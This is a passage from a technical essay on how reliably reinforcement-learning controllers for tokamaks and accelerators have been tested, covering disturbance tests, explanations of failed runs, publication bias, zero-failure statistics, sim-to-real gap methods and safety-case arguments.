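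KARA comes closer to a repeatable disturbance test because every run begins with a kick to the beam. Researchers there could freeze one policy and increase the kick until the policy no longer damped the oscillation. The beam at AWAKE also changes, and some policies there performed worse weeks or months after training. Because nobody changed the beam deliberately, those results don't show which part of the machine caused the decline or how large a change it took.

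### What a full test would record

Engineers who test a policy by disturbing the machine should report what they changed and by how much, in physical units, such as "beam heating rose from 2 to 6 megawatts". They should also report when they made the change, since a policy may tolerate it during a steady period but not while moving the plasma. They should repeat each size of disturbance several times, mix in undisturbed runs, and keep the policy frozen unless they are testing its ability to learn.

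Experimenters should report whether the run survived, the largest error and the recovery time. Most importantly, they should increase the disturbance until control is lost, by a definition chosen beforehand. On a tokamak, loss of control could mean that the plasma boundary stays more than 2 cm from its target for longer than 10 milliseconds.

| Live test | Size of disturbance | Timing | Repeats described | Level at which control was lost |
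|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIII-D, vertical loop off | Whole loop removed | At 3 s | 1 shot | Not reached |
| DIII-D, low-confinement policy in heated plasma | 7.5 MW, compared with 2 MW bursts in its reference | Heating ended at 5 s | 1 shot | Not reached |
| DIII-D, varied heating | Range shown in plots | During control | Not stated | Not reached |
| DIII-D, pellets | Not stated | During control | Not stated | Not reached |
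| TCV, beam heating | Normalised pressure up to 1.12 | Partway through control | 1 heated shot and 1 unheated | Not reached |
| Proton Synchrotron, wrong settings | +5° and −10° in phase, +7.5% in voltage | Before correction | 1 example | Not reached |
| Willow, injected drift | Shown in plots | During learning | Not stated | Only in simulation |
| Willow, spoiled settings | Enough to make the result random | Before learning | 1 example | Started beyond it, then recovered |

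In all the tokamak tests, the policy was still in control at the end. The tests therefore support claims about the disturbances applied, but not an estimate of how much more disturbance the policies could withstand. None of the tests changed the delay or the strength of the policy's commands, which the earlier delay example showed can be especially dangerous to change together.

### Stopping short of failure

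The tokamak teams don't explain why they didn't apply larger disturbances, but operators have good reasons not to lose a plasma on purpose, since doing so ends the discharge, uses up scarce machine time, and can damage the vessel. Losing a powerful beam has similar consequences. On the PSI cyclotron, Haj Tahar and colleagues reduced the size of their disturbances after some had tripped interlocks.

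Engineers can learn a lot without pushing the controller to failure. They can use a low-current plasma, stop the test when an error passes a safe limit, and return control to a standard controller they have already shown can recover from that point. They can also estimate some limits from how quickly the plasma settles. For example, the control software could briefly delay each of the policy's commands, then give the plasma a small push. The resulting oscillation takes longer to die away as the delay approaches the longest the policy can tolerate.

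The earlier model of a plasma with delayed feedback shows how this would work. With $K=250$ per second, a small oscillation dies away at a rate of about 49 per second if the delay is 4 milliseconds, and about 22 per second if it is 4.5 milliseconds. A straight line through these two points reaches zero at about 4.9 milliseconds, which is about 3% below the true limit of 5.06. The engineer would have made this estimate without making the loop unstable.

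On DIII-D, where the policy issues a command every 0.25 milliseconds, engineers could add the delay one control cycle at a time. They could measure the tolerance for stronger or weaker commands in the same way, by multiplying the policy's output by factors such as 1.1, then 1.2. These estimates would apply only to small movements around one operating point. The policy is nonlinear and the coils have limited voltage, so the controller could lose the plasma after a large disturbance even with a delay that it tolerates after a small disturbance.

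## Failures and shortfalls explained after the run

No tokamak team reports deliberately pushing a policy until it lost control, but some live runs went wrong. Researchers then searched the recorded data for the cause and sometimes changed the next policy in response. These analyses are often the only information available about how a policy fails, although it is rarely possible to identify a single cause from one run.

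Suppose $A$ and $B$ are two possible causes, and $E$ is what the researchers observed. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

If both causes would produce the observed error equally often, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the run gives no reason to prefer either. To choose between them, researchers need an observation that $A$ predicts and $B$ does not.

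### A more accurate policy that did worse on TCV

Tracey and colleagues tested three policies on the same simple task, holding a TCV plasma at a fixed current and shape for one second. One policy predated their study, one was trained with their updated software, and one was trained with that software and a stricter reward for shape. They also trained a policy with a stricter reward for the positions of a snowflake's two X-points and compared it with the 2022 snowflake policy. Each figure measured on the tokamak comes from one shot.

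| Policy | Error measured | In simulation | On TCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Shape | 0.688 cm | 1.209 cm |
| Updated | Shape | 0.350 cm | 0.698 cm |
| Updated, stricter reward | Shape | 0.178 cm | 0.863 cm |
| 2022 snowflake | X-points | 3.46 cm | 3.66 cm |
| Snowflake, stricter reward | X-points | 0.27 cm | 1.74 cm |

With the stricter shape reward, the error in the live run was about a quarter larger than the updated policy's. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the cause was a plasma resistance near the edge of the training range. That would explain why the error started low and grew during the discharge.

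To hold the plasma current $I_p$ steady against a resistance $R_p$, the ohmic coils must keep changing their own current. If the resistance is higher than expected by $\Delta R_p$, then after a time $t$ the ohmic current differs from its expected value by

$$\Delta I_{\text{ohmic}}=\frac{\Delta R_p\,I_p}{M}\,t,$$

where $M$ is the mutual inductance between coils and plasma. The policy therefore moves steadily further from the coil currents that it met most often in training.

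But drifting sensors would produce roughly the same pattern, an error that grows with time. The electronics calculate flux by adding up the voltage from a flux loop over time, so a small constant offset in the voltage becomes a steadily growing error in the flux.

Varying the resistance in simulation would show whether the stricter policy is more sensitive to it, but not whether resistance caused the error in this shot. To test that, the researchers could estimate the resistance in both live shots and simulate both policies at both values. If the stricter policy's simulated error rose from 0.178 cm to near 0.863 cm, and grew with time as it did on the machine, the explanation would be convincing. If the error stayed near 0.2 cm, they would need another explanation.

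The difference of 0.165 cm between the two live shots could also be due to chance. When Tracey and colleagues trained five policies for this task with the ordinary reward, the 95% confidence interval for the average simulated error was ±0.221 cm, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 cm between trainings. Retraining either policy, or running the shots on another day, might have reversed their order. Training several copies of each policy would account for variation between trainings, and alternating the two policies over several shots would account for variation in the machine.

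Whatever the cause, the figures do support the researchers' conclusion that lowering the simulated error further would bring little. If the simulated error and the error from the sim-to-real gap are independent, their squares add. The updated policy's gap error would then be

$$\sqrt{0.698^2-0.350^2}\approx0.60\text{ cm}.$$

Even a policy that was perfect in simulation would improve the live result only from 0.70 to 0.60 cm.

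### The snowflake that disrupted

The snowflake policy with the stricter reward took control at 0.45 seconds, set up two X-points 34 cm apart, and brought them to the intended separation of 6.7 cm. The plasma disrupted 0.578 seconds after the handover. According to Tracey and colleagues, the policy had had trouble keeping the plasma's shape consistent, the vertical oscillations had grown, and the active X-point (the one that sets the plasma boundary) had switched back and forth.

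These observations describe the failure well but don't establish what started it. When two X-points are close together, their magnetic flux is nearly equal, so a small vertical movement can change which one is active. The switching may therefore have been a symptom of the oscillation, but it may also have driven it, because each switch abruptly changes the boundary that the policy controls. Alternatively, the stricter reward may have produced a policy that reacts more sharply to small errors and so tolerates less delay.

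If the oscillation was already growing before the first switch, switching cannot have started it. Reconstructing the plasma every 0.1 milliseconds, as the researchers did for their other shape comparison, would be fast enough to show which came first. They could test the third idea by adding delay in simulation and comparing the new policy with the 2022 one.

The X-point error of 1.74 cm covers only the time when the policy was in control. Tracey and colleagues describe it in the text as a 59.7% reduction from the earlier experiment, but the reduction calculated from their table is about 52%. The policy that placed the X-points more accurately also lost the plasma, so X-point error alone is a poor reason to prefer it.

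Tracey and colleagues used their remaining new shot to test a faster way of training, in which they split a long discharge into three pieces and let some simulated runs start partway through. Coil currents could jump between the pieces, so a policy might have learned to run them up too high before a reset. The team saw no sign of this in the live shot, but they give no error figures for it.

### When the plasma current fell on EXL-50U

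When the plasma current began to fall in EXL-50U shot 20177, the plasma drifted from its target height and oscillated more, although the policy's weights had not changed. Xing and colleagues attributed this to model mismatch.

That term covers two problems with different remedies. The simulator may model a falling current poorly, or it may model it well enough but the policy was trained too little on it. Xing and colleagues could tell which problem occurred by rebuilding their simulator from the recorded equilibria of shot 20177 and running the frozen policy through the same period. If the simulated plasma also drifted and oscillated, training on such periods would probably help. If it stayed steady, the simulator would be missing something, and more training in it would be unlikely to help.

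A plausible cause of the oscillation is that the policy's corrections became too strong as the plasma current fell. In a simple rigid model, the force that pulls an elongated plasma off-centre grows with the square of the plasma current, while the force from the fast coils grows with the plasma current times the coil current. Halving the plasma current therefore doubles the displacement that a given coil current can correct. The policy described in the paper takes only the plasma's height as input, so it would keep responding as if the current were still high, and corrections that are too strong can make a control loop with a delay oscillate.

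The two symptoms may well have separate causes, since overcorrection explains the drift less easily. As the plasma current falls, it induces currents in the vessel wall, which could push the plasma steadily in one direction. An integral term would counter such a push, but the live policy may not have had one.

It would also help to know whether the standard PID controller loses accuracy when the current falls. If it does, the problem comes partly from the plasma and is not specific to the learned policy. Xing and colleagues propose using more robust design methods or identifying the plasma's response during or between shots, and acknowledge that their integral correction is not enough.

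### The boundary shift on DIII-D

Subbotin and colleagues blame the boundary shift in shot 201382 on higher pressure and a 15% drop in total coil current. The second may be a result of the first. For a roughly circular plasma, the vertical magnetic field needed to stop the ring from expanding is

$$B_v=\frac{\mu_0 I_p}{4\pi R}\left[\ln\frac{8R}{a}+\beta_p+\frac{l_i}{2}-\frac{3}{2}\right],$$

where $R$ and $a$ are the plasma's major and minor radii, $\beta_p$ is its pressure relative to that of the magnetic field its own current produces, and $l_i$ describes how peaked the current is. With $R/a=2.7$ and $l_i=1$, raising $\beta_p$ from 0.5 to 1 increases the required field by 19%. A policy that supplied the field for the lower pressure would fall about 16% short.

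The resemblance to the reported 15% is only suggestive. Total current in the shaping coils is not the same as vertical field, and a simple shortage of vertical field would not explain why the plasma's centre stayed on target. The power supplies could also have contributed, because some of DIII-D's coils share a connection that can store charge and limit the current the supplies deliver. Subbotin and colleagues modelled the coil electronics, but an error in that model could also have left the currents too low. Comparing the voltages the coils received with those the model predicts for the same commands would test for such an error.

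The second session's policies did better, but the new treatment of pressure in training was only one of several changes.

| Policy | Reference plasma | Starting states | Probes and flux loops | Pressure in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL24 #1 | High confinement | 119 from 5 shots | 56 and 38 | Fell during each run |
| RL24 #2 | Low confinement | 1,898 from 9 shots | 56 and 38 | Fell during each run |
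| RL25 #1 | High confinement | 2,230 from 14 shots | 48 and 30 | Constant during each run |
| RL25 #2 | High confinement | 2,230 from 14 shots | 46 and 23 | Constant during each run |

The new pressure treatment is the most likely reason for the improvement, because the two RL24 policies make some of the alternatives less likely. RL24 #2 had 16 times as many starting states as RL24 #1, yet its errors still grew with pressure, so a larger dataset was probably not enough by itself. A high-confinement reference was probably not enough either, since RL24 #1 had one and its shape error also grew with pressure. Using fewer sensors is unlikely to have helped. However, a high-confinement reference and a large dataset might have worked in combination, and the plasmas also differed between the sessions.

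Training one more policy to tell these apart would have taken little computing, since Subbotin and colleagues trained each of theirs in less than 24 hours on 512 processor threads.

### Repairing a fault that engineers already know

The TCV power supplies that stuck at zero current are a different case, because the engineers knew the cause. Degrave and colleagues added a penalty to the reward, and the policy learned to raise the voltage whenever a coil's current reversed.

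The penalty was a sensible repair, and simpler than modelling the fault. But the simulator still contained no stuck supplies, so the policy learned to avoid the conditions that cause sticking and was never trained to recover from it. The training therefore gives no indication of what the policy will do if a supply sticks anyway. The supplies also stuck only occasionally, so a few reversals without sticking would be weak evidence that the penalty had solved the problem.

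More generally, an engineer can write a penalty only for a fault that someone has noticed and can describe in the simulator's variables. This penalty does not protect against a supply sticking at some other current or a magnetic probe failing during the shot. Freezing a random coil for a random time during training would cover more failures, including some that nobody has seen on TCV, but only those that resemble a frozen coil.

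### Early trouble with plasma rotation

Plasma in a tokamak rotates around the ring, and differences in rotation speed between its layers may help to keep it stable. *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Control* (Char, Abbate and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to control such a difference on DIII-D with a learned policy. The team trained a neural network on 15,534 past shots to predict the plasma 100 milliseconds ahead, then used the network as a simulator to train the policy. On the machine, the policy adjusted the power and torque of the heating beams. The team tested it separately on targets for normalised pressure and for rotation.

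Char and colleagues found feedback control "more challenging" than feedforward control. They say the policy showed clear promise for pressure, but make no such claim for rotation in their summary of the results. To help narrow down the cause of any problem, they had also planned to use the predictive network alone, without the policy, to design feedforward commands. These commands worked well, so the network had learned something useful about the plasma. That makes the policy, or the live measurements it depended on, a more likely source of the difficulty.

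The network may still have contributed to the problem, though, because a feedback policy may stray further from past practice than planned commands do. Char and colleagues also found that the network was overconfident, meaning that real values fell outside its predicted ranges too often. Its average calibration error was about 0.3, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is the worst possible. They think this was partly because the recent shots used for testing differed from the older ones used for training. Rotation was also harder to measure than pressure, since the target depended on two profiles, and an error in either would give the policy wrong information.

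Live measurements remained a problem in later work. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) trained their predictive networks on smooth profiles that a reconstruction code had calculated after each shot, but the live policy had to use a faster estimate. They tried training on the fast estimates instead, but these were so noisy that the network did not learn well. A simple check, requiring no machine time, would be to feed the frozen policy both versions of the profiles from old shots and compare its commands. If the commands differed a lot, the measurements alone could explain poor tracking.

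### Failures that are easier to repeat

Accelerator teams can often recreate the conditions in which a policy failed, which makes an explanation much easier to test. At COSY, the cause of the earlier policies' beam losses was fairly clear, because the researchers had written the reward and could see that it left out beam loss. After they changed the reward, they ran trials without such losses.

A successful repair doesn't always reveal the cause of a failure. At the CERN Proton Synchrotron, a rough first correction by another network would have helped whether the learned policies had too little training on large errors or the simulated beam profiles were inaccurate far from the target. Knowing which explanation is right may not matter for daily operation, but it would help predict whether the system would work with a different beam.

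Quantum experiments are even easier to repeat, but researchers don't always follow up a small shortfall. Reuer and colleagues' policy without memory took more cycles than the threshold rule. They could have checked whether drift was the cause by alternating the two every few seconds, so that both experienced nearly the same drift.

### Failures that nobody publishes

All these failures come from studies that also reported successes, so they are not a representative sample of failures. A team whose policy never controlled the plasma may not publish at all. A failure with a likely cause and a fix is also easier to publish than an unexplained one. The published record may therefore make failures look rarer and easier to explain than they are.

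A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Let $p$ be the true share of policies that work on the machine. Suppose teams publish every success but only a fraction $q$ of failures. If the share of successes among published policies is $s$, then

$$p=\frac{qs}{1-s+qs}.$$

Suppose nine out of ten published policies worked. If teams publish every failure, the true success rate is also 90%. If they publish one failure in five, it is 64%, and if they publish one in twenty, it is 31%. Counting successful papers is therefore a very poor way to estimate the true rate. This is not evidence that the rate is low, because nobody knows what fraction of failures is published for these machines.

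Milder selection happens within published work. Tracey and colleagues describe the snowflake disruption in the body of their paper but leave it out of the abstract and conclusions. Carnegie Mellon University's release on Char's DIII-D work, *Exploring Reinforcement Learning To Control Nuclear Fusion Reactions*, opens by presenting the work as a significant step towards clean energy. The difficulty with feedback is easier to find in the research paper than in the release.

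The later rotation project also changed between its first announcement and the full paper. In a 2025 conference abstract, Sonker reported "effective sim-to-real transfer" and successful rotation control, and planned a paper on rotation and density. The 2026 paper, probably about the same trial, covers only rotation. Sonker and colleagues describe promising live results and a noticeable gap between the training and live profiles. It is unclear whether the density work failed, the team never tested it, or they are saving it for another paper.

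Tokamaks have one advantage here because operators number their shots. The seven EXL-50U shots that Xing and colleagues scored include 20175, 20177 and 20179. Shots 20176 and 20178 may have belonged to another experiment, or the policy may have controlled them too. A table of every shot scheduled to use the policy, with one line on what happened in each, would settle such questions. Wu and colleagues came close to this by accounting for every scheduled shot on HL-3.

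Such a list would omit projects that produced no paper. To cover those, the facilities would have to publish the lists themselves, ideally naming the policy and its purpose before each session. They already plan and log their shots, so most of the information should exist.

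## What a small number of runs can establish

The tokamak studies mostly report between one and about a dozen live shots per policy. A policy that kept control of the plasma in every one could still fail fairly often in later shots, though basic probability gives a limit on how often.

### The limit after a clean record

Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ in each run, and the outcome of one run doesn't affect the others. The chance that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. To get a limit with 95% confidence, we rule out every value of $p$ that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value left satisfies $(1-p)^n=0.05$, so

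$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 7 | 34.8% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 22 | 12.7% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Showing that a policy fails in at most 0.1% of runs would take about 3,000 discharges, all controlled by the policy and all without a failure. That is about twelve times as many as the 251 discharges in the recent EXL-50U series.

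The failure rate may be much lower than the limit, so the limit is not an estimate of it. A policy that never fails would complete ten runs without a failure, but a policy that fails in a quarter of its runs would also do so about 6% of the time.

The result also depends on what counts as a failure. In the 22 live trials at ARES, the policy never left the beam worse than at the start, so with 95% confidence the rate of that failure in similar trials is at most 12.7%. If failure means missing the 20-micrometre target, the policy failed in 13 of the same 22 trials.

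### When the limit doesn't apply

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and sample the conditions in which people will use the policy, that the policy stays the same, and that the count includes every attempt. Each published campaign probably violates at least one of these assumptions.

Shots on the same day, like those of the two later DIII-D policies, may succeed or fail together. If their outcomes were completely dependent, ten shots would provide no more evidence than one, and the limit would rise from 25.9% to 95%. The seven shots that Xing and colleagues scored on EXL-50U are numbered between 20150 and 20179, so they probably took place close together too. The ARES trials were spread over nine days, but counting days instead of the 22 trials would still raise the limit from 12.7% to 28.3%. The right limit is probably between those two figures.

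On TCV, Degrave and colleagues trained a separate policy for each type of plasma, with small changes to the reward. The policies' combined successes are evidence about the training method. A failure rate for the method would have to count each policy as one trial, including those that never worked. At ARES, the count would include the earlier policies that failed on the machine. The Google system and the PSI cyclotron controller raise a similar problem, because their learning continued or resumed between tests.

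The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the test runs. Even a thousand clean runs at steady plasma current would provide little evidence of how a controller would handle a falling current, which upset the EXL-50U policy.

With so few runs, leaving out one failed attempt can greatly lower the calculated limit on the failure rate. If a policy fails once in twelve takeovers, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 33.9%, but a reader would calculate 23.8% if the paper reported only the eleven successes. Among the tokamak studies, only the one on HL-3 accounts for every scheduled shot.

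### Comparing takeovers with whole discharges

In the EXL-50U series, vertical displacement caused 77% of the 95 disruptions, or about 73 disruptions in 251 discharges (29%). Ten clean takeovers by the learned policy give an upper limit of 25.9% on its failure rate. This limit can't be compared with the standard controller's 29%, because it is per takeover and the 29% is per discharge.

Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary discharge lasts one second and is equally likely to fail at any moment. Ten takeovers of 0.2 seconds each add up to two seconds, the same as two whole discharges. Under the standard controller, the chance of getting through two discharges without a vertical disruption is

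$$(1-0.29)^2\approx 0.50.$$

So a policy no better than the standard controller would have a 50% chance of completing all ten takeovers. If each takeover lasted 0.1 seconds, the chance would be 71%.

On the same assumptions, it would take either 44 clean takeovers of 0.2 seconds or nine complete discharges under the policy to show with 95% confidence that the policy has a lower rate of vertical disruptions. The real numbers could be quite different, since plasmas probably fail more often while the current is rising or falling than while it is steady. Complete discharges would be the better test because they include those phases.

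We can't infer from the PID controller's record in the same shots whether it fails less often than the policy. PID controlled each of the seven scored plasmas just before the policy did and lost none of them, but the comparison includes only plasmas that survived until the handover, as in the DIII-D tearing experiments.

### Thirteen wins out of 22 at ARES

At ARES, the learned policy finished closer to the target than Bayesian optimisation in 13 of 22 live trials. A sign test asks how often a result at least this good would occur if each method were equally likely to win any trial:

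$$P(\text{13 or more wins})=\frac{1}{2^{22}}\sum_{k=13}^{22}\binom{22}{k}\approx 0.26.$$

A fair coin would do at least as well about one time in four, so the number of wins is weak evidence that the policy is better. The policy would have needed 16 wins to bring that probability below 5%. At the same 59% win rate, it would need about 80 trials to reach that threshold.

The count discards the sizes of the differences, however. It treats a win by 1 micrometre the same as a win by 100. The policy's average final error was 29 micrometres, compared with 58 for Bayesian optimisation. With the reported standard deviations of 48 and 41 micrometres, the standard error of the difference is

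$$\sqrt{\frac{48^2+41^2}{22}}\approx 13.5\text{ micrometres},$$

so the difference of 29 is a little over twice its standard error. A gap that large in the policy's favour would occur by chance about 2% of the time if the errors followed a bell curve. They don't, since at least one of the policy's trials went badly wrong, and this rough calculation also ignores that both methods had the same targets. Kaiser and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could run a better test that compares the methods trial by trial and uses the size of each difference. I would expect it to favour the policy, though less decisively than the simulations did.

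The 22 live trials are much stronger evidence that the policy's win rate in simulation did not carry over to the machine. In simulation, the policy won 96% of the time. At that rate, the chance of 13 or fewer wins in 22 trials would have been less than one in ten million. The live comparison differed from the simulated one in several ways, including the number of steps each method could take, so the simulator's physics may not be the cause.

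### What one stable run can show

Control engineers could reasonably object that counting runs ignores the physics. In the highly elongated plasma on TCV, an uncorrected vertical displacement grows at more than 1.4 kHz. Over 100 milliseconds, or about 140 growth times, it would grow by a factor of $e^{140}$, which is more than $10^{60}$, so the plasma would hit the wall almost at once. If the plasma is still in place after 100 milliseconds, the policy must have been stabilising it, and a single run is enough to show this without 299 repeats.

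This is a good argument. We can also estimate how much instability the policy could have left. Suppose noise displaces the plasma by 1 millimetre at the start of a run of length $t$, and the plasma never moves more than 10 centimetres. Any remaining growth rate $g$ must then satisfy

$$g<\frac{\ln 100}{t}.$$

For 100 milliseconds, this limit is 46 per second, about 3% of the original growth rate. A run of 0.9 seconds would lower it to about 5 per second. Degrave and colleagues calculated the growth rate from a linear version of their simulator, so the figure of 140 growth times depends partly on the model, but the argument would be almost as strong with half as many.

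All 140 growth times in the run share the same plasma resistance, control delay and sensor calibration, so they test the policy 140 times in nearly the same condition. The failure rate from instability is the probability that a new run will have conditions in which the policy does not keep the plasma stable. One long stable run shows only that the policy works in one condition.

Suppose the policy is unstable in 20% of the conditions that operators will meet. A single run has an 80% chance of being stable, in which case the plasma will stay in place whether the run lasts 140 growth times or 14,000. Ten runs in independently drawn conditions would all be stable about 11% of the time, and making each run longer would hardly change that figure.

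A control loop that is stable in one run is normally also stable under nearby conditions. The run doesn't show how far conditions can change before the loop becomes unstable, which is what a stability margin measures. In the earlier example of a plasma with delayed feedback, the loop was stable with a delay of 5 milliseconds, but a 1.5% stronger response would have made it unstable.

### Adding simulated runs

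Engineers can run thousands of simulated trials for every live shot, but to use those trials as evidence about the machine, they need to know how wrong the simulator can be. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) describes a way to measure this error and include it in the simulation.

Researchers repeatedly put a robot in a random position, gave it a random command, and measured how far its next position was from the model's prediction. They took the largest error in $N$ such measurements as the sim-to-real gap. If more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of all errors were larger than this gap, the chance of seeing no such error in $N$ independent measurements would be less than $(1-\epsilon)^N$. This is the zero-failure calculation again, with a large model error in place of a failure. For small wheeled robots, 600 measurements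 showed with 95% confidence that at most 0.5% of errors exceed the gap. For a four-legged robot, 100 measurements gave an upper limit of 3%.

Akella and colleagues then added a random error, up to the size of the gap, at every step of the simulation. They looked for controllers that behaved safely in at least 99% of simulated runs, with 95% confidence. In tests on real robots, all 40 runs with the wheeled robots and all 10 with the four-legged one succeeded. At the same confidence level, those real runs alone would support upper limits on the failure rate of only 7.2% and 25.9%, so most of the claimed assurance comes from the simulation.

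Two weaknesses would matter on a tokamak. First, the measured gap applies to one step at a time. If each step has an independent 0.5% chance of an error larger than the gap, about 63% of 200-step runs would include at least one. Such an error need not cause a failure, but the simulation no longer covers the whole run. A one-second run on TCV has 10,000 steps. To keep the total chance of an oversized error below 1%, engineers could aim for a chance of one in a million per step, which would take about 3 million independent measurements to check. At 10,000 measurements per second, that requires some 300 seconds of plasma, about as much as 299 clean one-second runs. Second, consecutive measurements in a plasma are far from independent.

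Second, the random errors in the simulation push in a different direction at each step and partly cancel out. A real simulator's errors may all push in the same direction, for example if a coil is weaker than expected. These errors can add up and move a plasma much further than random ones of the same size.

The method also needs measurements from the states the new policy will reach and the commands it will issue. Robots can try random commands safely, but an operator who applied random voltages would quickly lose an elongated plasma. Archived shots under PID control are easier to get, but their commands differ from those the new policy will issue.

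Researchers are still developing such methods. An earlier study, *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), used simulators to find a lower limit on a real robot's performance, and *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) has a similar aim. None of the tokamak, accelerator or quantum studies reports using a measured gap between simulator and machine in this way. ARES would be a good place to try, since its magnets can be set to random values within safe limits. Kaiser and colleagues already have 300 simulated trials in which the policy never made the beam worse, enough to put an upper limit of just below 1% on the chance of a worse beam in the simulator. They would still need to show how far that limit applies to the accelerator.

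### Searching for rare failures

The worst-case search described earlier can find failures that random tests would miss. A 2020 survey by Corso and colleagues of black-box safety validation (testing a controller without examining its internal workings) also covers methods for finding the most likely failure and for estimating how often failures occur.

To estimate a rate, engineers can deliberately draw difficult conditions more often than they occur in practice, then correct for having done so. If $P(\rho)$ is the true probability of condition $\rho$ and $Q(\rho)$ is the probability used in the test, the estimated failure rate is

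$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F(\rho_i)\,\frac{P(\rho_i)}{Q(\rho_i)},$$

where $F$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the true failure rate is one in 10,000. Ordinary random tests need about a million runs to estimate it to within 10%. If engineers can choose $Q$ so that a tenth of the runs fail, and the correction is the same for each failure, about 900 runs are enough.

That saving depends on knowing $P$, which nobody has measured for most of these machines. The search must also sample every important kind of failure, because the estimate omits any kind it misses. And the simulator has to be accurate in extreme conditions, where engineers have usually checked it least.

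At ARES, Kaiser and colleagues saw the policy occasionally make the magnets oscillate, and policies trained from different random starts did the same. They don't know why. They also scanned a grid of targets in simulation and found poor results scattered among good ones with no clear pattern. In another simulated test, switching off the third focusing magnet before the policy began raised the average error from 16 to 40 micrometres. The study doesn't report a search for the worst case, which could combine such a fault with different incoming beams and targets.

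### Using earlier evidence

Engineers rarely start a live campaign knowing nothing about a policy. A Bayesian calculation lets them include what they already believe. They describe their beliefs about the failure rate $p$ with a probability distribution, then update it after each run. If every value of $p$ seems equally likely at first, the 95% limit after $n$ clean runs is

$$1-0.05^{1/(n+1)}.$$

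For ten runs this limit is 23.8%, close to the earlier 25.9%. Suppose the engineers count their simulations as equivalent to 50 clean live runs. The limit is then 5.7% before the first live run and 4.8% after ten. The final limit is low almost entirely because the simulations were counted as 50 runs, and the ten live runs do little to test that decision. None of the studies of learned controllers reports such a calculation. If one did, readers would need to see the limit both with and without the earlier evidence.

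Littlewood and Strigini explained the general problem in a 1993 paper on validating extremely reliable software. If we start with no strong beliefs, a period without failures gives only about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. The same is roughly true of runs. Starting from the assumption that every failure rate is equally likely, the chance that $n$ clean runs will be followed by $n$ more is

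$$\frac{n+1}{2n+1},$$

or 52% for $n=10$. For a target such as one failure in a billion hours, testing would take more than 100,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing cannot establish such rates unless people already have very strong grounds for confidence, and that those grounds are hard to come by.

A research tokamak doesn't need a failure rate nearly as low as one in a billion hours, so their argument doesn't rule out useful testing. But as the required failure rate falls, more of the case for a controller has to come from things other than runs without failures, such as physics, safeguards and a well-checked simulator.

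### Putting the evidence into one argument

Engineers in safety-critical industries often set out such a case as a structured argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for this, developed at the University of York. The method starts from a safety requirement for the whole system and works down to claims about the learned part. Engineers must support each claim with evidence and state the assumptions that connect the two. They must also justify treating a simulator as representative, have the testing done independently of development, and monitor the key assumptions while the system is in use.

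The guidance mainly concerns networks trained on fixed datasets. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning. A separate team writes a test plan that the developers don't see. In the paper's example, a simulated delivery vehicle must reach its goal at least 60% of the time, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of trips.

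In 500 random trials, the vehicle reached its goal 60.8% of the time and averaged 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. In 250 trials that began close to the obstacle, it reached its goal 57.6% of the time and averaged 23.5 unsafe steps, so Imrie and colleagues judged that it failed two of its requirements there. Average results can therefore hide failures from particular starting positions. A structured argument also still needs statistics. A result of 60.8% in 500 trials is compatible with a true rate as low as about 57%, so the vehicle had not convincingly met the 60% requirement even in the random trials. The average of 15.5 steps also doesn't show that every trip stayed below 20.

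For the vertical-position policy on EXL-50U, the top-level requirement could be that it causes no more vertical disruptions than PID control. Hawkins and colleagues suggest an existing system as one possible source of such a standard. Failure could mean that the plasma moves 5 centimetres from its target height, the point at which Xing and colleagues ended a training episode. An outline of the argument might look like this:

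| Claim | Evidence so far | Assumption that needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| The policy holds the plasma while the current is steady | More than ten stable takeovers, with errors for seven | The record includes every attempt, and later plasmas will be similar |
| It can hold plasmas it has not yet controlled | Simulated tests on four shots | The simulator predicts shots that nobody has fitted it to |
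| It is in command only in suitable conditions | None, since it stayed in command when the current fell in shot 20177 | A monitor can detect unsuitable conditions early enough |
| PID control can recover the plasma if the policy fails | Scheduled returns to PID, including one after which the plasma moved a long way | PID can recover a plasma that the policy has displaced |

None of the live studies presents an argument in this form. A full one might be excessive for a 200-millisecond trial, because the York process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for a car's emergency braking system. But even a one-page version would show that the third claim on EXL-50U has no support yet, which is easy to miss when reading about successful takeovers.

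Dividing the argument this way can also reduce the number of live runs. The guidance allows a reliable fallback to take some of the burden off the learned part. The chance of losing the plasma is

$$P(\text{policy fails})\times P(\text{fallback fails}\mid\text{policy has failed}).$$

If the policy completes 29 runs without failure and the fallback succeeds in all 29 recovery tests, the 95% upper limit on each failure rate is about 9.8%, and the product of the two limits is just under 1%. Confidence in the product is at least 90%, because either limit could be wrong. This takes 58 tests instead of 299, although the confidence isn't quite the same. The recoveries would have to start from the kinds of states that a failing policy leaves behind, including cases where a faulty sensor has misled both controllers. Easy recoveries from a steady plasma would make the fallback's failure rate look much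 smaller than it is.
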